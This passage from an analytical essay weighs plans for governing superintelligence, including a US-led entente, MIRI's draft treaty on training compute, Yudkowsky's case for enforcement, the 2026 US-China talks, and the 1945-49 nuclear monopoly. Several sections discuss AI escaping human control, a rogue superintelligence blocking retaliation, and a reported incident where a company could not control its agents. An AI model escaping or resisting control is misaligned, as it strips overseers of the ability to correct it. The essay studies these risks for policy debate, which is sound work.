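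Amodei says little about how the coalition would use such an advantage. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, researchers at MIRI, consider this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), under a scenario they call the US National Project. The American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. To succeed, it has to keep its lead, prevent theft of its models, avoid a war and retain control of its own AIs. It must then turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage and use that to stop everyone else's AI development, without letting a faction at home seize power. Barnett and Scher consider this path very dangerous and prefer an internationally agreed halt.

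Even after winning, the coalition would have to keep policing data centres and chip factories everywhere. Amodei hopes that the benefits of membership would persuade most countries to join, which would make policing much easier. But if even one country refused every offer, the coalition would have to use force or accept the risk.

### Who controls what the winner builds

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, replied soon after the first essay with *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that the strategy is flawed and harms American security, whatever one thinks about ethics or geopolitics. He thinks that nobody knows how to control machines that outperform people at everything, and that a race leaves no time to learn, so the machines would end up in control whichever country built them first. He would prefer each country to ban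 such systems at home out of self-interest, and to compete in building AI tools that people can control.

Amodei thinks AI is easier to control than critics such as MIRI believe. In his view, they wrongly picture an AI as pursuing a single goal with perfect consistency. In Anthropic's research, models seem to learn a range of humanlike characters from their training text, and further training selects among these. He thinks humanity's chances are good if it acts carefully, and a lead would give it time to be careful.

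A lead of a year or two may not be long enough to find a reliable method of controlling AI. If researchers had a 20 per cent chance of finding one each year, they would have a 36 per cent chance of finding it within two years and an 89 per cent chance within ten. A short lead would therefore be enough only if the problem is fairly easy or if AI greatly speeds up the research. In the July incident, one of the leading American companies could not control the agents it already had. This is some evidence for Tegmark's view, but it does not show that two more years of work would fail.

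Bauschard makes a related objection that does not depend on MIRI's pessimism. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies almost irrelevant. Amodei could answer that an AI may be extremely capable and still obedient. That is possible, but the plan depends on the same system being both, and so far there is more evidence of growing capability than of reliable obedience.

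### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence make racing self-defeating. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments know this. If they are right, the paper argues, the winner would have to overcome three barriers before it could benefit from winning.

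The first barrier is war, because a rival that expects permanent defeat as soon as the United States succeeds has a reason to attack beforehand. The second is loss of control, which competition makes more likely. Even if the United States overcomes both, whoever directs the project may gain enough power to undermine liberal democracy at home. If the country had a 70 per cent chance of overcoming each barrier, and the three chances were independent, it would have only a 34 per cent chance of overcoming them all.

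Many supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too. A simple calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. Suppose the United States values victory at 100, joint restraint at 60, and either catastrophe or Chinese domination at 0. If both countries race, each has an equal chance of winning. The winner's AI escapes control with probability p.

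| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 60 | 0 |
| The United States races | 100 × (1 − p) | 50 × (1 − p) |

If p is 10 per cent, racing is worth 90 to the United States when China holds back and 45 when China races. Racing is the better choice in both cases, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If p is 50 per cent, racing alone is worth 50, and the United States should hold back as long as it expects China to do the same. The threshold for holding back is 40 per cent, or lower for someone who thinks extinction much worse than Chinese domination.

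Much of the disagreement between Amodei and his critics is therefore about p. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent should want joint restraint, while someone who thinks the risk is small has a reason to race even against a trustworthy China. They also disagree about trust. In January Amodei could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian states to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is no real way to enforce a halt. If the United States is sure that China will race, it does better by racing too, even at a high p, so proposals for a joint ban depend heavily on verification.

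### How rivals would respond

The danger of war is an example of the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. A state arms itself for protection, its neighbour cannot be sure of its intentions and arms too, and both end up less safe. The entente would worsen this problem if its members' claims about AI are correct. Chinese leaders could not tell an embargo meant to buy time for safety research from one meant to prepare for conquest. They would also have to consider what a later American president might do with the lead.

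They could act before they were defeated. NDTV reports that China has avoided buying some chips that the United States is willing to sell, in order to develop its own industry. China can also restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American firms need for missiles and drones, and many American data centres depend on Chinese components. China might also sabotage a rival's project before it could succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a system of deterrence on this threat.

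The September essay got a hostile reception in China even though it called for slowing down. As the newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance. A policy adviser who wrote to The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The adviser cited research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. This is only indirect evidence, because the research was on the public rather than the leaders who would negotiate.

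The rivalry may also rest partly on a misunderstanding. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used talk of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. It also presents signs that this story misrepresents China's priorities in AI. Anthropic gains commercially when Chinese competitors cannot buy chips, which is a reason to check Amodei's claims about China carefully, though export controls could still be the right policy.

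Supporters of the entente reply that if the democracies hold back alone, they may lose their lead and get nothing in return. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Anthropic also thinks a lead would help its efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. A country that is behind has more to gain from a mutual limit, but it also has a reason to refuse any limit that would keep it behind for good. China would therefore find it hard to accept an offer to stop while the democracies stay ahead "as far as possible".

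### Who belongs, and who only receives

The plan assumes that democracies are safer holders of great power than autocracies. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the American political magazine Current Affairs, calls this a shockingly simple picture of good democracies and bad autocracies. It argues that authoritarianism is about how a state treats its own people and does not make that state a threat to others. The writer is more afraid of the United States, which had just invaded another country.

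Amodei shares some of this fear, as the limits he proposes for democracies show. He would also answer that a state's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do once AI makes conquest easy. But that is also true of democracies, which might be tempted by conquest for the first time. His limits would have to be in force before the coalition became dominant, because afterwards no outsider could enforce them.

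Developing countries are mostly recipients in the plan. *Machines of Loving Grace* promises them vaccines, better crops and AI economic advisers, and Amodei hopes that their economies might grow by 20 per cent a year. He asks how their governments could adopt such advice while respecting self-determination, but he describes no assembly or vote through which later members could change the coalition's standards. An Indonesian government that joined in, say, 2030 would accept rules that richer countries had already written. It could stay out, but the coalition would aim to put it at a disadvantage for doing so.

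Someone in Jakarta might still gladly trade a vote on chip policy for a cure for malaria, but less so if the coalition's founders can withdraw the benefits whenever they like. Kumari worries more broadly that if the United States and China dominate advanced AI, their decisions could shape its governance everywhere, whichever of them leads.

### What exists so far

The nearest thing to an entente is Pax Silica, a partnership that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, a non-binding statement of shared aims. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which are not democracies, joined in January 2026. Pax Silica therefore covers much of Amodei's first step, but without his requirement that members be democracies. It gives nobody the authority to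 stop either members or outsiders from training a dangerous system.

China has promoted its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Chinese officials have stressed its potential benefits for developing countries. It has no power to compel anyone, but countries that dislike the American terms may now be able to turn to it instead, which would weaken the entente's threat to isolate those that refuse.

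The embargo is also incomplete. In September 2026 NDTV reported that the United States still restricted the most advanced chips and chip-making equipment, but that Donald Trump had been open to selling China some powerful chips and had avoided harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia. Chinese models had come closer to American ones, often at a fraction of the cost. The American government wanted the lead, but Trump rejected Amodei's call for the slowdown that the lead was supposed to make possible.

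A dominant coalition would have to be able to find and stop a forbidden training run in any country. In 2026 the United States could not even stop Chinese companies from using its best chips, which they could rent remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia.

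## Rival powers that jointly forbid superintelligence to everyone

An enforced halt would make China a founder of the coalition instead of its main target. Washington would not have to find and stop Chinese training runs against Beijing's will, because each government would stop its own companies and the two would police the rest of the world together. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary from MIRI's governance team. The paper estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. It concludes that a halt must cover every country, including those that refuse to sign.

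### What the draft forbids

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would act only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and any Council member could veto that body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, and the Council might invite some to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

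The limits depend on the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The last column below is based on the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
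|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | A week at most |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |

The ban starts below the amount of computation that leading developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10^23 operations.

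If Indonesia joined, a university in Bandung could train small models without asking anyone. To train anything larger, it would need both an American and a Chinese inspector to visit, and either could refuse permission.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Private companies could still own the chips. Inspectors would watch them with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the operators' claims. New chips are fairly easy to track, because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of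 fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A hundred clusters of 16 chips, hidden in different buildings, could complete a forbidden training run in about a week if they worked together as efficiently as a single machine. They would cost about 50 million dollars at 2025 prices. This would be illegal, because the draft counts linked clusters as one. Slow connections between buildings would also waste much of the computing power. A better method of training over slow connections would make cheating easier, so the draft forbids research on such methods.

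It also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without permission. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

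Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This seems manageable for the leading companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate have around 5,000 researchers. But millions more people know the basics, and a few of them could work on a new approach with ordinary computers. That probably makes restricting research the hardest part of the ban to enforce.

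The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Since either founder can veto a change to the limits, one government could keep them in place even if everyone else wanted to relax them.

### How far this is dominance

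A country that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, though at first it could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If it tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. The draft justifies even pre-emptive action as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed whether a state may strike before one. Treating a training run as grounds for self-defence would require a very broad reading of the article.

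In relation to outsiders, then, this is a dominant coalition. Its purpose is narrow, but the draft allows for devices that would let the Council switch off chips remotely when it cannot verify what they are doing. In an economy that depended on AI, two governments with that power could pressure other countries over matters unrelated to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse chip monitoring and the tracking of researchers. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might leave unrivalled power with between one and ten people. This is a strong reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who expects it in a century, or never, would be accepting the Council's power to avoid a much more remote concentration of power.

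Neither founder would dominate the other, since neither could force the other to obey without risking a nuclear war. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the Council's consensus, so China could block an inspection near Shanghai and the United States could block one in Texas. Each would rely on its own satellites, spies and informers to detect cheating, and would keep to the ban largely because it expected its own cheating to make the other resume development. For the two countries that matter most, the plan thus departs from the argument that only a power nobody can defy can prevent catastrophe.

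### Law and airstrikes

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) defends enforcing such a ban by force. He wrote it after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and some people blamed those who warn of extinction. Yudkowsky distinguishes such attacks from lawful violence, which, when it works as it should, comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn in order to avoid it. A taxpayer knows that the police will not come for her if she pays, but she has no similar way to avoid being firebombed by a stranger.

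He also argues that private violence could not stop superintelligence. If an attack closed one company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Closing 5 per cent of the world's AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, not save 5 per cent of humanity. In his view, only states acting together can apply force as widely and reliably as a ban would need.

The dispute over strikes dates to a 2023 Time article in which Yudkowsky wrote that countries must "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". One objection is that bombing a country that never signed the treaty is an act of war. Yudkowsky answers that he meant conventional strikes by states, as a last resort, to protect a ban that was already working. He thinks stating the threat openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out. He suggests that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because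 he mistook polite British warnings for weakness, and that Saddam Hussein similarly misread American diplomacy before invading Kuwait.

His hardest case is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the United States and China threaten to destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk.

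This answers the charge that he was inciting private violence. But such a strike would still be war, and his case is that this war would be better than letting the data centre run. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent may well agree, but at 1 per cent it is much harder to justify risking a nuclear exchange over one data centre, particularly if inspectors are unsure what is inside.

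The draft treaty also would not make the use of force as predictable as Yudkowsky wants. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the computing limits for up to thirty days. Scher and colleagues add that no agreement can stop a member from taking whatever protective action it thinks necessary. A country outside the treaty might therefore have to guess what the United States, China and several other members would each tolerate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but doubted that states reliably provide it, since many make exceptions to their own rules.

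Even perfectly predictable force can be unjust. Yudkowsky's own example is a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest. An Indonesian could avoid the coalition's missiles by obeying it, but obeying would not give her a say in what it forbids.

### The nuclear comparison

Yudkowsky cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty to answer people who say that a ban would need a worldwide tyranny. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has never given ordinary people daily orders. Yudkowsky argues that a ban on superintelligence would likewise require nothing of nearly everyone, because few people have the billions of dollars needed to smuggle chips into a secret data centre.

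The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted a nuclear war. They did not sign it until 1968, more than twenty years after Hiroshima and six years after the Cuban missile crisis. An earlier attempt at international control, the Baruch Plan, had failed. Governments may be unable to wait for a comparable AI disaster before they act.

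The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent for attacking countries that refuse to join. Nobody bombed India, Pakistan or Israel for acquiring nuclear weapons outside it, and they faced much milder consequences than the draft treaty would impose on countries that stay out. The best-known strikes on nuclear sites hit countries that had signed. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in 2025. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack on Iraq.

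Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside their agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their ban would have to treat outsiders much more harshly than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The treaty's success is therefore weak evidence that governments would enforce such a ban.

A ban on superintelligence might be easier to keep than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for two reasons. First, the treaty lets five countries have nuclear weapons while forbidding them to its other members, which has caused lasting resentment. The AI ban would apply to the United States and China too, although they would control its terms. Second, countries would have less reason to break the ban, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would not protect them the way a nuclear bomb protects a small country. This second advantage depends on governments believing that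 they could not control a superintelligence.

### Whether rivals would keep to it

Powerful states break promises when it suits them. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and twenty years later Russia seized Crimea. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested a bomb in 2006. The 21 years in between can also count in the treaty's favour, since a similar delay to superintelligence might give researchers time to solve alignment. The delay would help little if alignment takes fifty years to solve, or if the cheating country starts with a nearly finished system.

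Governments may also be more tempted to cheat than they were with nuclear weapons. Both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, but a government may expect to win a race to superintelligence. In November 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general.

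Inspections could make up for some of this confidence. In the earlier example, the United States values victory at 100, joint restraint at 60, and losing control of AI or losing to China at 0. If it breaks the ban and China notices early, both countries race on equal terms. If China doesn't notice, the United States wins unless its AI escapes control. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control, cheating is worth 90 on average if China has no chance of noticing, but less than the 60 from restraint once the chance of early discovery passes two thirds. If the chance of losing control is 30 per cent, a 29 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating the worse choice. A government that is not very afraid of AI might therefore still keep to a ban if its rival was likely enough to detect cheating.

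Secret programmes can be large, however. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, in violation of a treaty, from 1975 until the early 1990s, and Western intelligence missed it for most of that time. Unlike that treaty, the draft AI treaty provides for many inspectors. They would be more useful against small and medium-sized countries than against the founders, who can veto inspections of their own suspicious sites.

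A ban that only some countries obeyed might be worse than none. The most careful companies would stop, and a dictatorship that carried on in secret could overtake them. This worry is fairly weak for Russia, which would need years to gather the chips and researchers. It is stronger for China, if China is only six months behind. China has similar reason to worry about the United States, which would enter the agreement with more of the best chips.

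Both governments would first have to believe in the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Concern is widespread, but there is no consensus, and governments can accept a scientific consensus and still do too little, as they have on climate change. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist and suggest starting with transparency and other measures to build trust.

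Delay would make their plan harder to carry out. The plan focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Once they can, inspectors will also have to check what people use finished models for, which would be far more intrusive. By September 2026, Amodei was already warning that AI had begun to help build its successors.

### The talks of 2026

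The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about a ban. At their White House meeting in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). These are the kind of early steps that Scher and colleagues had in mind, although neither government has said it is working towards a treaty like theirs.

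On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account mentioned human control of AI but no military limits. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to Volný's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

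Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", Frudd reported. At the same summit in Shenzhen, according to VOA, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

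The race continued in the meantime. Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead, and the Commerce Department introduced new restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies had been renting, TechRadar reported. In early December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, denied that his country was trying to strangle China but insisted on a balance of power in Asia that favoured the United States. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and Trump was due to meet Xi within days, for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

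US Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Britain is trying a milder approach. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use the country's year chairing the G20 group of large economies to agree a "pact" on AI safety at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, adds that few people know what form the pact would take and that Burnham would need American and Chinese approval.

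## A test from history: the American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Many people thought a war in which both sides had them would end civilisation, and some urged Washington to impose order on the world before anyone else could build a bomb. The American government instead offered to hand its monopoly to an international authority, on terms the Soviet Union would not accept. Neither an American empire nor an international authority emerged, and nuclear powers have not yet fought the war people feared.

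### Russell's case for a world government

The best-known advocate of using the monopoly was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He was writing *The Bomb and Civilization* (Russell, 1945) when news of Nagasaki arrived. He expected other countries to have bombs before long, and thought the next war would then destroy every large city, laboratory and seat of government, leaving small farming communities like those of the Dark Ages. He argued that either war or civilisation had to end, and that ending war required an international authority with sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and enough troops to overcome any resistance.

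Russell feared that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to this. His second choice was for the Americans to use their temporary superiority to disarm every country that refused a close military alliance with them. This might take "one or two wars", which he thought they would quickly win. He considered this course less desirable but still better than the end of civilised life, and he expected the American government to refuse it out of respect for international justice.

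Russell went further in "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War" (1946), arguing that the West should press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviets to give way. He had supported the appeasement of Hitler and now thought he had been wrong. In his view, each concession encourages a larger demand, until one demand is intolerable and war comes anyway. Five American periodicals turned the article down before the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed it, according to BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's archives.

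In *Russell's leviathan*, Lippincott traces this reasoning to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people can escape a war of all against all only under a ruler with overwhelming force. Russell applied the argument to states. Alan Ryan, who wrote a study of Russell's politics, objected that it does not explain how states trapped in such a war could get out. In Lippincott's reading, Russell's answer was that one very powerful nation would probably have to go first.

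In November 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. He urged the West to become so strong that the Russians would see they could not win a war. He also wanted the Western alliance to impose itself on the whole world and remain uniquely powerful "until the world has been educated into a unified sanity", but he did not say who would decide when that had happened.

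### How far he endorsed war

After the talk, someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell replied that, if "the present aggressive Russian policy" continued, there were three possibilities: war before Russia had atomic bombs, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. He later came to prefer submission to nuclear war.

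Newspapers reported that Russell wanted to attack Russia. In a letter to The Times, which BRACERS reproduces, he denied urging immediate war but said the democracies should be ready to use force and should make that clear to Moscow. Scholars still disagree about how to describe his position.

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three policies: attacking the Soviet Union regardless of what it does, threatening war unless it accepts international control and expecting it to agree, and making the same threat but expecting it to refuse. Perkins argues that Russell publicly held the second from 1945 to 1947 and never held the first. In September 1945 Russell wrote to a friend that only an American war on Russia could save the world, and that he "should not dream of advocating" it. But in a private letter of May 1948 to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent,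 he endorsed the threat and said he did not think the Russians would "yield without war". He thought such a war would be worthwhile.

Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that even Perkins concedes too much. In Blitz's view, Russell threatened war in order to prevent it, just as a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession is not campaigning for an execution. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, had in effect already argued that the threat was too extreme for the distinction between threatening war and advocating it to matter, because Russell was demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Russell wrote in October 1945 that if it refused, a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find". Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right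 to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist.

Perkins and Blitz are right that Russell hoped to avoid a war. But Russell admitted in 1959 that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Whether people in Moscow lived or died would have depended on Stalin's answer, and they had no say over him or Russell.

### The Baruch Plan

From 1946 Russell wanted the West to make Moscow accept the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. The experts who drafted an earlier version thought inspection alone would fail, because a country running its own plants could secretly divert material. If the authority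 alone could run such plants, any national plant would be proof of cheating.

Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Countries would first have to set up the authority, the inspections and the penalties. Once these were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining secrets.

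The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the authority would probably have had a Western majority. The Americans feared that if they disarmed first, they would have no protection against a country that cheated.

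In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) criticised the American government for refusing to renounce the bomb until other countries accepted its terms. He wanted to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it refused, to start one without it and let it join later. Blitz thinks this would have postponed the main problem, since a world government without the Soviet Union could not have prevented a Soviet bomb.

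In December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and the talks had failed by 1948. A different order of steps might not have helped, because Stalin had already made building a bomb an urgent priority in August 1945.

MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would avoid the quarrel over the veto, because both founders, the United States and China, would have one. That should make the treaty easier for China to sign than the Baruch Plan was for the Soviet Union.

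### Why the monopoly never became dominance

The United States had few bombs. Lackey gives two in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. Figures the American government later released put the total for 1949 at 170. Delivering the bombs was also difficult. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the Strategic Air Command's bombers failed to take off. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the next year, no bomber completed its mission as planned.

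The Soviet Union also had an army that could invade Western Europe. An American military report of 1949 concluded that even a hundred accurately placed bombs would not stop it from moving west. Lackey therefore thinks that a preventive war in 1948 would have killed a great many Russian civilians and ended with Soviet troops occupying the continent. In a 1947 lecture, described in a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Russell predicted that Soviet troops would occupy Western Europe if war came after Russia had a store of bombs. He thought an earlier war would be short, and at Westminster School he said that "people who knew" had told him so. He had no way to check, because the size of the American stockpile was secret.

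Weakness only partly explains American restraint. The United States could have built bombs faster if it had meant to rule the world with them. George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) treats this restraint as a puzzle. Perkins notes that the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks, but having those plans did not mean the United States had decided to go to war. NSC-68, the main American strategy document of 1950, rejected preventive war. It argued that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", that many people at home and abroad would doubt it was just, and that it would leave the victors without a satisfactory international order.

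There was little public support for an ultimatum either. When Russell proposed one to the Royal Empire Society in December 1947, he shocked some of the liberals in the audience, according to The Spectator (1947). In his 1947 article on containment, the policy of patiently resisting Soviet expansion, the American diplomat George Kennan warned that public threats could leave the Kremlin unable to back down without losing prestige, even if it wanted to. Some prominent people did want to attack. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

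The American monopoly is some evidence that a coalition with a decisive lead would not automatically become a tyranny. It also weakens the case for relying on such a coalition to stop everyone else, because the United States had a complete monopoly for four years and did not stop the Soviet programme. The AI lead Anthropic hopes for is shorter, at 12 to 24 months.

### The war that did not come

In his April 1948 article "The Outlook for Mankind", Russell listed six possible futures. Three involved no world war: Russia might convert the capitalist world or return to capitalism itself, or the two sides might divide the world and leave each other alone. He thought the first two highly improbable and the third unlikely, although he liked it best. The other three were a world war ending in an American victory, a Russian victory or a draw. "I expect a war," he wrote. In the early 1950s he put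 the odds at six to four.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the bomb, likewise wrote in October 1947 that if the current trend continued for another six months, both governments would probably lose control of events.

The two sides did divide the world, and four decades later the Soviet system collapsed. Russell had listed both outcomes, but he misjudged how likely they were, largely because he did not see how a divided world could be stable. Lackey points out that Russell still had no analysis of mutual deterrence in 1959. Once each side could retaliate after a surprise attack, especially from submarines, neither could gain by striking first. Treaties and a direct line between the two capitals also added to this stability.

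The case for Russell's policy depended heavily on his forecast. Suppose that a war in which both sides had atomic bombs would be five times as bad as an early war in which only one side had them, and that either a successful threat or an early war would prevent the later one. If the later war has a 60 per cent chance of happening, threatening Russia is the better choice even if it is certain to refuse. If the chance is 10 per cent, the threat is worth making only if Russia would give way more than half the time. Lackey's facts about bombers and the Red Army suggest that the early war would have been much worse than this assumes. If it would have been three fifths as bad as the later one, and the chance of the later war is still 10 per cent, Russia would have to give way more than five times in six.

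However, the world's survival does not prove that the risk was low. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, is said to have dissuaded him. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Nobody can be sure whether other safeguards would have worked if these men had chosen differently.

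If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be about 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent. The absence of nuclear war since then therefore counts against Russell's belief that war was near, but it is consistent with a yearly risk high enough to make nuclear war likely within a few centuries.

Survivorship bias further weakens the evidence. Anyone who can look back on the Cold War will find that humanity survived it, whether the risk was large or small. This matters less for nuclear war, which would probably have left many survivors to record it, than for an AI catastrophe that caused human extinction.

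### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference is that atomic bombs do not choose targets or resist being dismantled, so each side only had to deter the other's leaders, who feared retaliation. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a rogue system might have no cities to lose and might be able to prevent retaliation. In that case, deterrence, which proved Russell wrong, would not work against it. Deterrence might still work between governments before anyone builds such a system, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes.

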